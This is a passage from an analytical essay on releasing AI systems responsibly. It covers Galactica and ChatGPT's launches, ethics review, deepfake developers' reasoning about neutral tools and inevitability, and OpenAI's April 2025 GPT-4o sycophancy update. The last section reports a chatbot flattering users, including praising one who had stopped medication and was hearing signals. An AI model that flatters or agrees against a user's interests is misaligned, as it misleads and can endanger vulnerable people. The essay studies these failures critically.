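Taylor still thinks the criticism was overblown, but he concedes that the team "probably took a lot more risk than we should have done". They wanted to be first and to collect real questions quickly to learn how people would use such a model. Collecting the questions was a genuine research purpose, but it meant opening the model to the people a disclaimer would help least.

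Galactica did have one real safeguard. The team filtered certain words to prevent offensive output, which probably explains the empty searches. The filter could block a topic but couldn't detect a false statement, so the disclaimers were the only protection against the model's main fault. (Testing can loosen standards in much the same way as research, as in OpenAI's 2026 incident, when safeguards were off for a test.)

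### Withdrawal as a remedy: ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica's demo. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview", free to use, that would gather feedback and reveal the system's strengths and weaknesses. Staff seem to have believed this description. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, described it to Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* as a taste of a more polished version of two-year-old technology. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), her colleague Liam Fedus recalled that it "couldn't even do arithmetic".

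ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. Others bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI was still learning from its users, but within the first week ChatGPT was too widely used for the label "preview" to fit.

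ChatGPT was easy to withdraw on its first day, as the word "preview" suggests, because it had no paying customers and nobody relied on it for work. Two months later OpenAI could still have switched it off, but a very large number of people would have lost access. Each new user also made it more likely that a rare fault would hurt someone. If a system seriously harms one user in a million, there is only about a 10% chance that it harms anyone among 100,000 users, so a trial of the size staff expected would probably have looked safe. Among 100 million users, about 100 would be seriously harmed. A developer therefore gets the evidence that might justify withdrawing a system mostly after the system has become hard to withdraw.

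Meta could easily end Galactica's demo because it controlled the website and the demo had been up for only three days. The withdrawal was still partial. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, published in The Conversation, notes that anyone could still get the model's code. Removing GPT-4chan from Hugging Face did not affect the copies that people already had.

OpenAI's staff said they labeled ChatGPT research because they had modest expectations and wanted feedback, so the label doesn't prove that the company was counting on being able to withdraw it. In addition to giving a disclaimer, OpenAI had used people's rankings of possible replies to train the model to give fewer harmful and untruthful answers, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*. ForkLog reports that OpenAI also used an external content filter and asked users to report the filter's mistakes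 and any new risks. OpenAI had plainly thought about harm, but its safeguards were imperfect and it underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT.

### Why ethics review often misses computing

In the dispute over GPT-4chan, Oakden-Rayner pointed out that medicine has a strong culture of ethics review because researchers once mistreated people, usually people with little power. The rules that followed were designed to protect patients and volunteers. In the United States, the main federal rule, known as the Common Rule, covers human-subjects research that the government conducts or funds. A human subject is, roughly, a living person whom the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Under the rule, review committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

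Much computing research falls outside these limits. A team that trains a model on public text may have no human subjects at all. The people it could hurt appear only after the release, as users or targets, and the committee isn't supposed to look that far ahead. A company that takes no federal money may not need a committee in the first place, and neither does a YouTuber. Other countries have their own rules, but it makes sense that of these four projects the Zurich experiment was the one known to have gone before a university ethics committee. Its researchers worked at a university and interacted directly with people. (Some institutions have since tried new review schemes designed for AI research.)

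Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues discovered how much people can miss under this arrangement. Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new drugs. A conference on chemical and biological weapons asked him to speak about how someone might misuse such software. The team had never considered the question in decades of work, and Ekins told WRAL TechWire that misuse was "the last thing on my mind". When they tried misusing their own system, they learned in one night how easily someone could use it to cause harm.

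The researchers had broken no rule. Their work involved no human subjects, their training hadn't covered misuse, and nothing in machine learning research required them to think about it. They did so only after an outsider asked about it. The result disturbed them enough that they stopped without refining the output or making any of the substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. When they published a warning in 2022, they left out details of the method. They also said they would restrict access to their own models and proposed that other developers check users' credentials and limit what the software will produce for them.

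### What withholding costs

Some experts thought the warning went further than the evidence. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed the software would really help. Von Csefalvay (2022) was blunter, calling the whole prospect an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey*. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the danger, but they don't show that the team should have published the missing details, which readers could do without.

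The stronger case for openness is that outsiders find faults. They needed less than three days to show how convincing Galactica's fabrications were and which subjects its filter blocked. DeepMind had built Sparrow, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, but withheld it over safety concerns, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports. Withholding Sparrow protected the public from its mistakes but also kept outsiders from finding them.

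Withholding a system also obstructs people who would use it well. A year after the Galactica demo closed, Pineau was still getting requests for the model. Researchers who build hate-speech detectors need examples of hate speech, and Kurenkov lists four papers that used models to generate them for that purpose. Restrictions can also fail. After Galactica, Meta made researchers fill in a form to get its next language model, Llama. Within about a week someone had leaked the weights, with a download link on 4chan, so people could get the model without filling in the form.

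These arguments justify giving outsiders access, but that doesn't require giving it to everyone on the first day. Black would have found the same invented papers if Meta had sent him a password. A selected group will miss some problems, because scientists don't use a tool the way students do and a developer may prefer to invite friendly testers. A company can deal with part of this by widening access in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. That delays full release by weeks or months, which seems acceptable when nobody can recall the downloads. As another compromise, Urbina and colleagues let the journal's reviewers see the details that they kept out of print, so independent experts could check the work without the method becoming public.

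## The belief that tools are neutral and progress inevitable

Withholding a hazardous system makes sense only if its developer shares responsibility for what strangers do with it and if withholding it would change what happens. Many developers doubt one or both. Some believe that tools are neutral, meaning that a technology has no moral character and only its users are responsible for what they do with it. Some believe that progress is inevitable, meaning that somebody will build the technology anyway, so one developer's refusal changes nothing. People often hold both beliefs, but neither requires the other. Someone who thinks a bomb is evil in itself may still think that another laboratory will build it.

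### Eleven members of a face-swapping project

Deepfakes are videos in which software has put one person's face on another person's body. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven members of a project that makes deepfake software and publishes the code for anyone to use and change. The project grew out of an algorithm that an anonymous Reddit user had posted. Its leaders stated publicly that they intended the software for ethical uses only, and they banned people who asked for help with pornography. They had reason to expect such requests, since in a 2019 count, 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without consent.

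The researchers chose this project because of its public stand on ethics, and treated it as an extreme case in which moral reasoning would be easy to see. They asked the project's leaders for permission and wrote the invitation with them. A leader then posted it on the project's chat server. All eleven people they interviewed were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Some wrote or tested code, some moderated discussions or helped users, and some used the software as a hobby or for a living.

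Eleven volunteers are too few to show how common a belief is, even within one project. A member who was quietly making pornography had good reason to ignore a leader's invitation, so the sample probably leans towards people with scruples. The researchers also watched the chat rooms and the work on GitHub, but most of their evidence is what people said about themselves. They also warn that open-source communities differ too much to generalise from one. The interviews are still good evidence of how people explain continuing with work that makes it easier for others to do things they object to.

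Members often cited the licence as an explanation. The project uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, copy and change the code, and requires anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same terms. The Free Software movement calls the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". One project leader said of this freedom that "we can't do anything about that". He had helped choose the licence, but by then he was largely right, because changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. Still, members hadn't seriously considered any alternative, and a moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project".

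The licence allowed the developers to add their own safeguards. Leaders had discussed a filter that would refuse pornographic images and a watermark that would label each video as fake. Many members saw "no point", because anyone could delete such a feature from open code. Some also felt that forcing it on people would invade their computers. One leader argued that if he added filters, somebody would fork the project, copying its code and developing a separate version without them. He expected users to move to that version, which would have no ethical rules or moderators.

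Other members said that the software was just a tool. One contributor argued that nobody blames the paint maker for an offensive painting, or Photoshop when someone uses it to put a face on another person's body. Others thought it was too late to stop. One said, "This genie's out of the bottle", and several pointed to rival programs that people would use if theirs disappeared. A leader reasoned this way even about a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software, saying that the people behind it would otherwise have used another app.

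Some of the reassurances contradicted each other. Several members thought deepfakes did little harm because good ones were hard to make, and one guessed that the developers kept the software difficult to put off people with bad intentions. But a leader said his whole aim was to make it as accessible as possible. Others argued that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. That might help against faked political speeches, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a pornographic video of her that they know is fake.

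One leader sometimes learned from crash logs, the reports a program sends its developers when it fails, that people were using the software for pornography. He told the researchers "I try not to read what those are" and conceded that one could argue he should ban those users, but said he wanted to make the software better and the reports helped him do it. This resembles wilful blindness, except that he had already seen enough to know what those users were doing. The leaders banned requests for help with any pornography because they couldn't tell who had consented. Some of the people in these users' videos may have consented, but he couldn't tell that from a crash log either.

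One member thought design did matter, because people who want to make abusive pornography mostly aren't interested in how the software works and "just want the end result". A built-in restriction would therefore stop many of them, though not the very good programmers.

### What "just a tool" gets right

The best argument that tools are neutral starts from the fact that the same code serves a satirist, a film student and a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend. The man chooses to do harm, and the developer has never heard of him.

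There is also a political argument for Freedom 0, which is that it protects users from developers and governments that might misuse the power to decide what people may do with a program. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview with Widder, the host recalled that the United States long treated encryption as a weapon, which left commerce abroad less safe because stronger encryption wasn't available there.

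Most of this seems right, but it shows only that the man is to blame, and his blame doesn't reduce anyone else's. In the Model Penal Code's terms, he acts purposely, while a developer who knew what people like him were doing may have acted recklessly. Whether she did depends on how large the risk was and what justified it.

The comparison with paint is persuasive because paint adds almost nothing to anyone's power to hurt people and is rarely used to hurt them. Face-swapping software adds more to that power, and a larger share of its use is harmful. One member who compared the software to Photoshop admitted that it was more powerful and had more potential to harm. The 2019 count covered published videos from every source, so it doesn't show what share of this project's users were making pornography, but a similar count of paintings would come nowhere near 96%.

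Better engineering doesn't help much either. Widder and colleagues distinguish harms that come from how a program is built from harms that come from how people use it. Open code is good at exposing the first kind because anyone can read it. One project member recalled a closed-source app, built on the same original algorithm, whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it that ran on users' machines. But fixing every bug in a face-swapping program makes it more useful to someone with a grudge.

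The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known attack on the idea that tools are neutral in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* His most famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a biography of Robert Moses, the planner built them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who would have taken a bus to the beach. If that is true, the bridges kept excluding people long afterward without further orders from anyone. Later writers have disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway. Winner also argued that some technologies practically require a certain kind of politics. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that any society with one needs a strict chain of command to control it.

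The case against the neutrality of face-swapping software rests on a modest claim, that a design can make some uses easier than others without deciding what anyone does. Widder said on the podcast that you can throw a gun like a frisbee and kill someone with a frisbee, but each is poorly suited to the other's use. He described a filter in open-source code as a "speed bump" that slows everyone down and stops people who can't program. He thought that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the people spared.

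The leader's worry about forks is a serious reply to this. One good programmer can remove the filter and publish the result, and then people who can't program can download the unfiltered copy. How much the filter achieves after that depends on how many people find the copy and whether anyone keeps it working as computers change. Widder and colleagues recommend studying this, and neither side can be confident until someone does.

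In a study by Widder and Nafus, an engineer said that his team had removed parts of its tools that made it too easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is it?). He accepted that anyone could still train a recognition system themselves, but his team no longer did part of the work for them.

### Would someone else have built it?

The belief that progress is inevitable implies that stopping one project prevents no harm, and one can test this with numbers. Suppose a project enables 1,000 harmful uses a year. If it shuts down and 80% of the users responsible switch to another program, the shutdown prevents 200 harmful uses a year. In general, if *N* is the number of harmful uses and *s* is the share of those users who switch, stopping prevents *N*(1 − *s*) harmful uses, which is zero only if every user switches.

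The members' main evidence was that rival programs existed. That is a good reason to think *s* is high, but it can't show that every user would go to the trouble of installing something else, and the researchers didn't try to measure how many would.

The worry about forks is a better argument than the genie, because it implies that stopping could make things worse. Suppose that each person who switches does *h* times as much harm with the new program, perhaps because nobody there bans requests for help. Stopping then prevents the equivalent of *N*(1 − *sh*) uses:

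| Share who switch | Same harm per use (*h* = 1) | 25% more harm (*h* = 1.25) | 50% more harm (*h* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 prevented | 375 prevented | 250 prevented |
| 80% | 200 prevented | 0 | 200 added |
| 95% | 50 prevented | 188 added | 425 added |
| 100% | 0 | 250 added | 500 added |

A developer with good rules and many worse rivals may have a real reason to continue, but only if the rules have an effect. The project's main sanction was to refuse help to anyone who admitted making pornography, and one of its leaders said such people "are not going to tell us". If the rules mostly affect people who reveal what they are making when they ask for help, *h* is probably not far above 1.

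Many members thought that stopping or restricting their work would only delay the technology, but a delay can itself prevent harm. If a feature would enable 1,000 harmful uses a month, a developer whose refusal held it up for three months would prevent about 3,000 harmful uses. In the podcast, Widder granted that deepfakes would keep improving without any one volunteer, but he thought they might improve more slowly, because many open-source projects are short of help.

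None of this shows that the project should have closed. Closing it would also have taken the software away from the satirists and film students, and the sums above leave them out. A filter costs them much less. If it stopped 10% of the 1,000 harmful uses, it would prevent 100 of them and leave nearly everyone else's work alone. Members who treated the choice as total control or none had no reason to do this calculation. (Each of the rival projects can also point to this one as proof that stopping is useless, which is part of how competition between developers keeps them all going.)

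### George the chemist

Sometimes the share is close to 100%. Joseph Rotblat's resignation from Los Alamos made no visible difference to the atomic bomb. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go on whatever George decides, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the work more zealously.

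If only consequences count, George should obviously take the job, because the research would go more slowly and his children would be better off. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that answer was right, let alone obvious. George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons, and the calculation treats that commitment as one more preference that other people's preferences can outweigh. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do, so George would not be responsible in the same way for weapons his rival built.

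The people whom the weapons would kill might find this precious. If George could slow the research down by years, his clean hands would be a poor return for their deaths. It is hard to say who is right when the stakes are that high, and Williams himself did not claim that integrity always wins. (In a companion case, in which a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, he thought the utilitarian answer was probably right.)

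But the argument for taking the job works only because George would do it differently from his rival. A developer who says that someone worse would replace him should be able to name something the replacement wouldn't do. The leaders of the face-swapping project could partly do this. They banned people who asked for help with pornography, whereas members said that a rival project's page linked directly to a porn site. But the leader who read the crash logs and kept improving the software did what any replacement would have done.

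Without that difference, being replaceable excuses very little. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had a second driver waiting. A developer achieves less by stopping if 80% of her 1,000 users would have switched, but if she continues, she still helps all 1,000.

### Responsibility in a chain of modules

George could refuse because someone made him an offer, and people who make deepfakes for a living can likewise refuse their clients. One of the eleven interviewees ran a marketing firm and said it followed the standards of journalism associations. Another professional turned down pornographic requests by telling clients that the material might be illegal. Maria Pawelec has since interviewed professional deepfake developers for a paper in *AI and Ethics*. According to the University of Tübingen's *Decent deepfakes?* (2024), she wanted to learn how aware they were of the technology's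 many effects and what role ethics played in their everyday work.

Many AI engineers never meet a client or a user, because they build one part of a system that others will finish. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; final version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The engineers often accepted that harms were real but thought that dealing with them was the job of someone else, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain.

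The paper connects this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that other people can use without knowing what is inside. Large systems would be very hard to build without modularity, but it also sets what each engineer is expected to ignore.

The engineers furthest from the user were the most inclined to call their work neutral. One likened his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, and said somebody else had turned the pipe into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm]", he said, "because I didn't make the gun."

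An engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because other people had written it. He did not expect anyone to check his output for bias, because it was only a demonstration, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

A technical lead at a virtual-reality company also left some responsibility to others, even though he was much closer to the users, who worked in the defence industry. His company had programme managers who dealt with customers, and he said this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". A person can make the same division between technical and social concerns in their own thinking. A researcher who worked on AI for the military worried about measurable bias in a weapon, but was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice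 of targets.

Growth makes this worse. One user researcher knew all his clients and was confident that none was doing harm, but he expected to lose that knowledge once the software went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients. Another employee said his company was so focused on growing that ethical AI was "not really a big concern at this point".

AI components often mix so thoroughly that nobody can separate them afterwards. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares the result to a blended soup and argues formally that different combinations of earlier components can produce final systems that behave identically, so nobody can tell from a system's behaviour alone which components went into it. This undermines developers' claims that a harm came from someone else's module, because often nobody can check them, but it also makes it harder to prove that the harm came from their own. *Recourse, Repair,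 Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the outcome a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (October 2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans found similar reasoning in a wider group. They interviewed 44 people, 13 of them twice, whom they found through the public attendance lists of AI events on LinkedIn. About half were data scientists, researchers or software engineers, and the rest included managers, entrepreneurs, a lawyer, a diplomat and a salesperson. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2023, so the evidence was already years old at publication, and the study covers people who work around AI more than people who decide what to release.

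These professionals most often blamed the data for AI's harms. A participant the study calls Edward said in 2021 that AI had no moral component, since the same methods could track dissidents in China or count whales. Simon, the salesperson, described people building "bits on bits on bits on bits" until no one understood the whole. Darius expected developers to keep building larger models whether that was good or bad, and added, "It's not for me to judge". But Manish said that developers could not close their eyes and blame the data, and Erik had talked a government out of automating scholarship decisions even though his company stood to get the work.

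### Reason or excuse?

Such beliefs may lead people to build hazardous systems, or people may adopt them after deciding to build. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviewed the literature and named perceived neutrality and modularity among four common barriers to responsible work. Calling them barriers implies that the belief comes first, which is plausible, but interviews can't establish it because a sincere reason and a later excuse sound the same. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how such ways of thinking affect the development of AI.

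Some evidence suggests that the beliefs are sincere and have real effects. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts, not making excuses. He had opened the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for ethics research. A belief can also keep people from considering alternatives. The members of the face-swapping project barely considered a more restrictive licence.

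Other evidence suggests that the project's leaders used futility as an excuse. They applied the argument inconsistently. Users banned from the forum could look for help elsewhere, just as users who ran into a filter could look for an unfiltered copy, yet the leaders banned people and left out the filter. Bans took little effort and helped the project's reputation, which mattered after Google and GitHub had penalised it. A filter would have taken work and might have driven users away. The leader with the crash logs also said first that the reports were useful to him, and only then that he couldn't stop people anyway.

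Engineers can also change how they act when they see who might be harmed, without changing their beliefs about technology. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study watched videos that a client had supplied for what it called "object tracking". They showed garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the system would count their breaks as doing nothing. None of her team wanted the job, so they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. She may have been the only one who had watched the videos. This is one study volunteer's story, but it suggests that distance from the people affected may matter as much as any belief about tools.

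Most likely, someone joins a project because the work is interesting, then learns from the other members that tools are neutral and that the technology can no longer be stopped. When a crash log turns up, he already has a reply. These ideas didn't make him join, but they may help him stay. They can also be useful to an organisation whether or not anyone believes them. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes the portrayal of AI as inevitable or beyond meaningful human control in its framework of conditions that leave nobody accountable.

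Better evidence would have to connect beliefs to decisions. Researchers could ask programmers what they think before they join a project, then follow them to see whether their beliefs predate the job or develop on it. They could also recruit several hundred maintainers of open-source AI tools, give a random half of them reliable figures on how many harmful uses a default filter has prevented in similar projects, and count how many in each half add one. If the figures lead many more people to add a filter, the belief that filters are useless was holding them back. If people accept the figures and still leave the filter out, something other than that belief was stopping them.

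## Growth targets and the tests that decide a launch

Unlike volunteers who maintain an open-source program, a company with investors has to show that more people use its product each month, so it needs a way to measure use. By April 2025, OpenAI was paying close attention to the share of ChatGPT users who came back each day or week. That is a sensible measure, and people choose it without meaning any harm.

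The measure then starts to shape the product. Engineers train new versions partly on what users liked. They run an A/B test on the best candidates, giving different versions to two random groups of users and comparing what the users do. The company launches the version with the better results unless there is evidence against it, and usually only measured evidence is enough. Managers can weigh a rise in users returning daily against a measured rise in complaints. But if nobody has measured a harm, in practice they treat it as zero, even when some of their colleagues suspect that it isn't.

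### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a postmortem on an April 2025 update that went wrong in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests.

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to sample prompts. Several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

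Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The change in weights alone makes training push the model towards flattery.

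OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. One, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test.

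| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus some answers on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
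| Expert testers | How the model felt in long use | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of the checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The Financial Times had reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing (Georgetown Law *Tech Brief*, 2025). More time might not have helped here, because the tests that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users.

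The testers therefore had only their impressions to weigh against three sets of good results. OpenAI recalls asking whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. If the managers knew about that discussion, though, they overrode a warning about a fault their own rules discouraged,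 which is worse than overriding a vague dislike of the new style.

In fairness to OpenAI, a company that held back every update some tester disliked would release very little. OpenAI has also not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

### Rollback and promises

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law collected worse examples. In one, a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

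By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

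In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. By October, OpenAI had added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. This was firmer evidence of a change in how the company makes decisions, though OpenAI gave no example of a launch stopped because of the new tests.

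### What the Times investigation added

HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain conversations that went wrong over months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

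This decision is harder to defend than the launch of HH. In April the managers could say that nobody had shown them the problem clearly. When they restored GG they knew about it, and they still preferred the gains they could measure. (Altman's word was "annoying", so he may have thought that he was leaving people with an irritating chatbot and not a dangerous one.)

Earlier signs had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

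Some staff had warned of the general danger years before. In 2020 the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer artificial friends, and some of its users came to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Others at the company argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

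The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and OpenAI by then faced five wrongful-death suits. This count can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, because people also become delusional without a chatbot. Like other counts that rely on journalists, it probably also misses many cases.

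OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had gathered more systematic evidence in late 2024, when they surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes. The findings don't show which came first, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. But a company that measures success by usage would count these heavy users among its best results.

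OpenAI disputed the scale of the problem more than its existence. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

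In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Platformer reported a large backlash when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o, and some people felt they had lost a friend.

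In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

The evidence that safety slowed OpenAI's growth is weak. Turley's remark is one manager's explanation, and GPT-5 had changed in many ways besides its warmth. Growth also recovered. Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

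### A test that catches the gain and misses the harm

Even a company that counts distress can overlook a rise in it. Suppose 50,000 people use the old version of a chatbot for a week and another 50,000 use a new one. All the figures in this example are invented except the starting rate of severe distress, which comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, including people whose condition has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

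| | Old version | New version | Rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who return daily | 25,000 (50%) | 25,500 (51%) | 3.2 |
| People in severe distress | 35 (0.07%) | 50 (0.10%) | 1.6 |

The standard error is roughly the size of difference that chance tends to produce. With *n* people in each group and rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*). That is 0.32 percentage points for daily return and 0.018 points for distress. Analysts usually treat a difference as real once it exceeds about two standard errors, so the test detects the rise in return but misses the rise in distress.

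Managers would see that daily return had gone up and that distress showed "no significant change", even though the measured rate of distress had risen by more than 40%. If that rise is real and the company gives the new version to 800 million weekly users, another 240,000 people will be in severe distress in a given week. A test of this size has only about a 37% chance of detecting such a rise. To raise that chance to 80%, the company would need about 150,000 people in each group.

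A finding of no significant harm does not prove that there is no harm. Statisticians have a stricter test for guardrail metrics, the measures a company wants to protect while it improves something else. In this non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the data rule out any harm larger than a limit chosen in advance. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends running it alongside the usual test for deterioration. In the invented example, the data are consistent with anything from a tiny fall in distress to a rise of 0.066 points, or about 530,000 people. With a limit of 0.01 points, or 80,000 people, the new version would fail.

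This protection requires a larger test, which exposes more people to a version that might hurt them. Even a harmless update would need about 860,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing with that limit. At the rates above, the larger test would cause about 260 extra cases of distress, far fewer than 240,000. OpenAI has enough users to run such a test, but a small startup may not.

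A real test would be even harder. OpenAI finds these cases by flagging conversations, and it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. The false alarms appear in both groups and make a true difference harder to see. A one-week test would also miss distress that takes two months to develop. In April 2025, OpenAI wasn't looking for distress in its users' conversations, so the second row of the table would have been blank.

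### Do return visits measure usefulness?

OpenAI has a good reply to the charge that it was chasing attention. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because people come back to useful things.

Much of this is surely right. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 40% of usage as practical work such as drafting, planning or programming, and only 11% as personal reflection, exploration and play. If an update makes the model better at writing code, programmers should come back more often, and a company that ignored how often they returned would know less about whether it was helping them.

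But people also come back for other reasons. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, for instance by joking, confiding and claiming feelings. In the larger trial, each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

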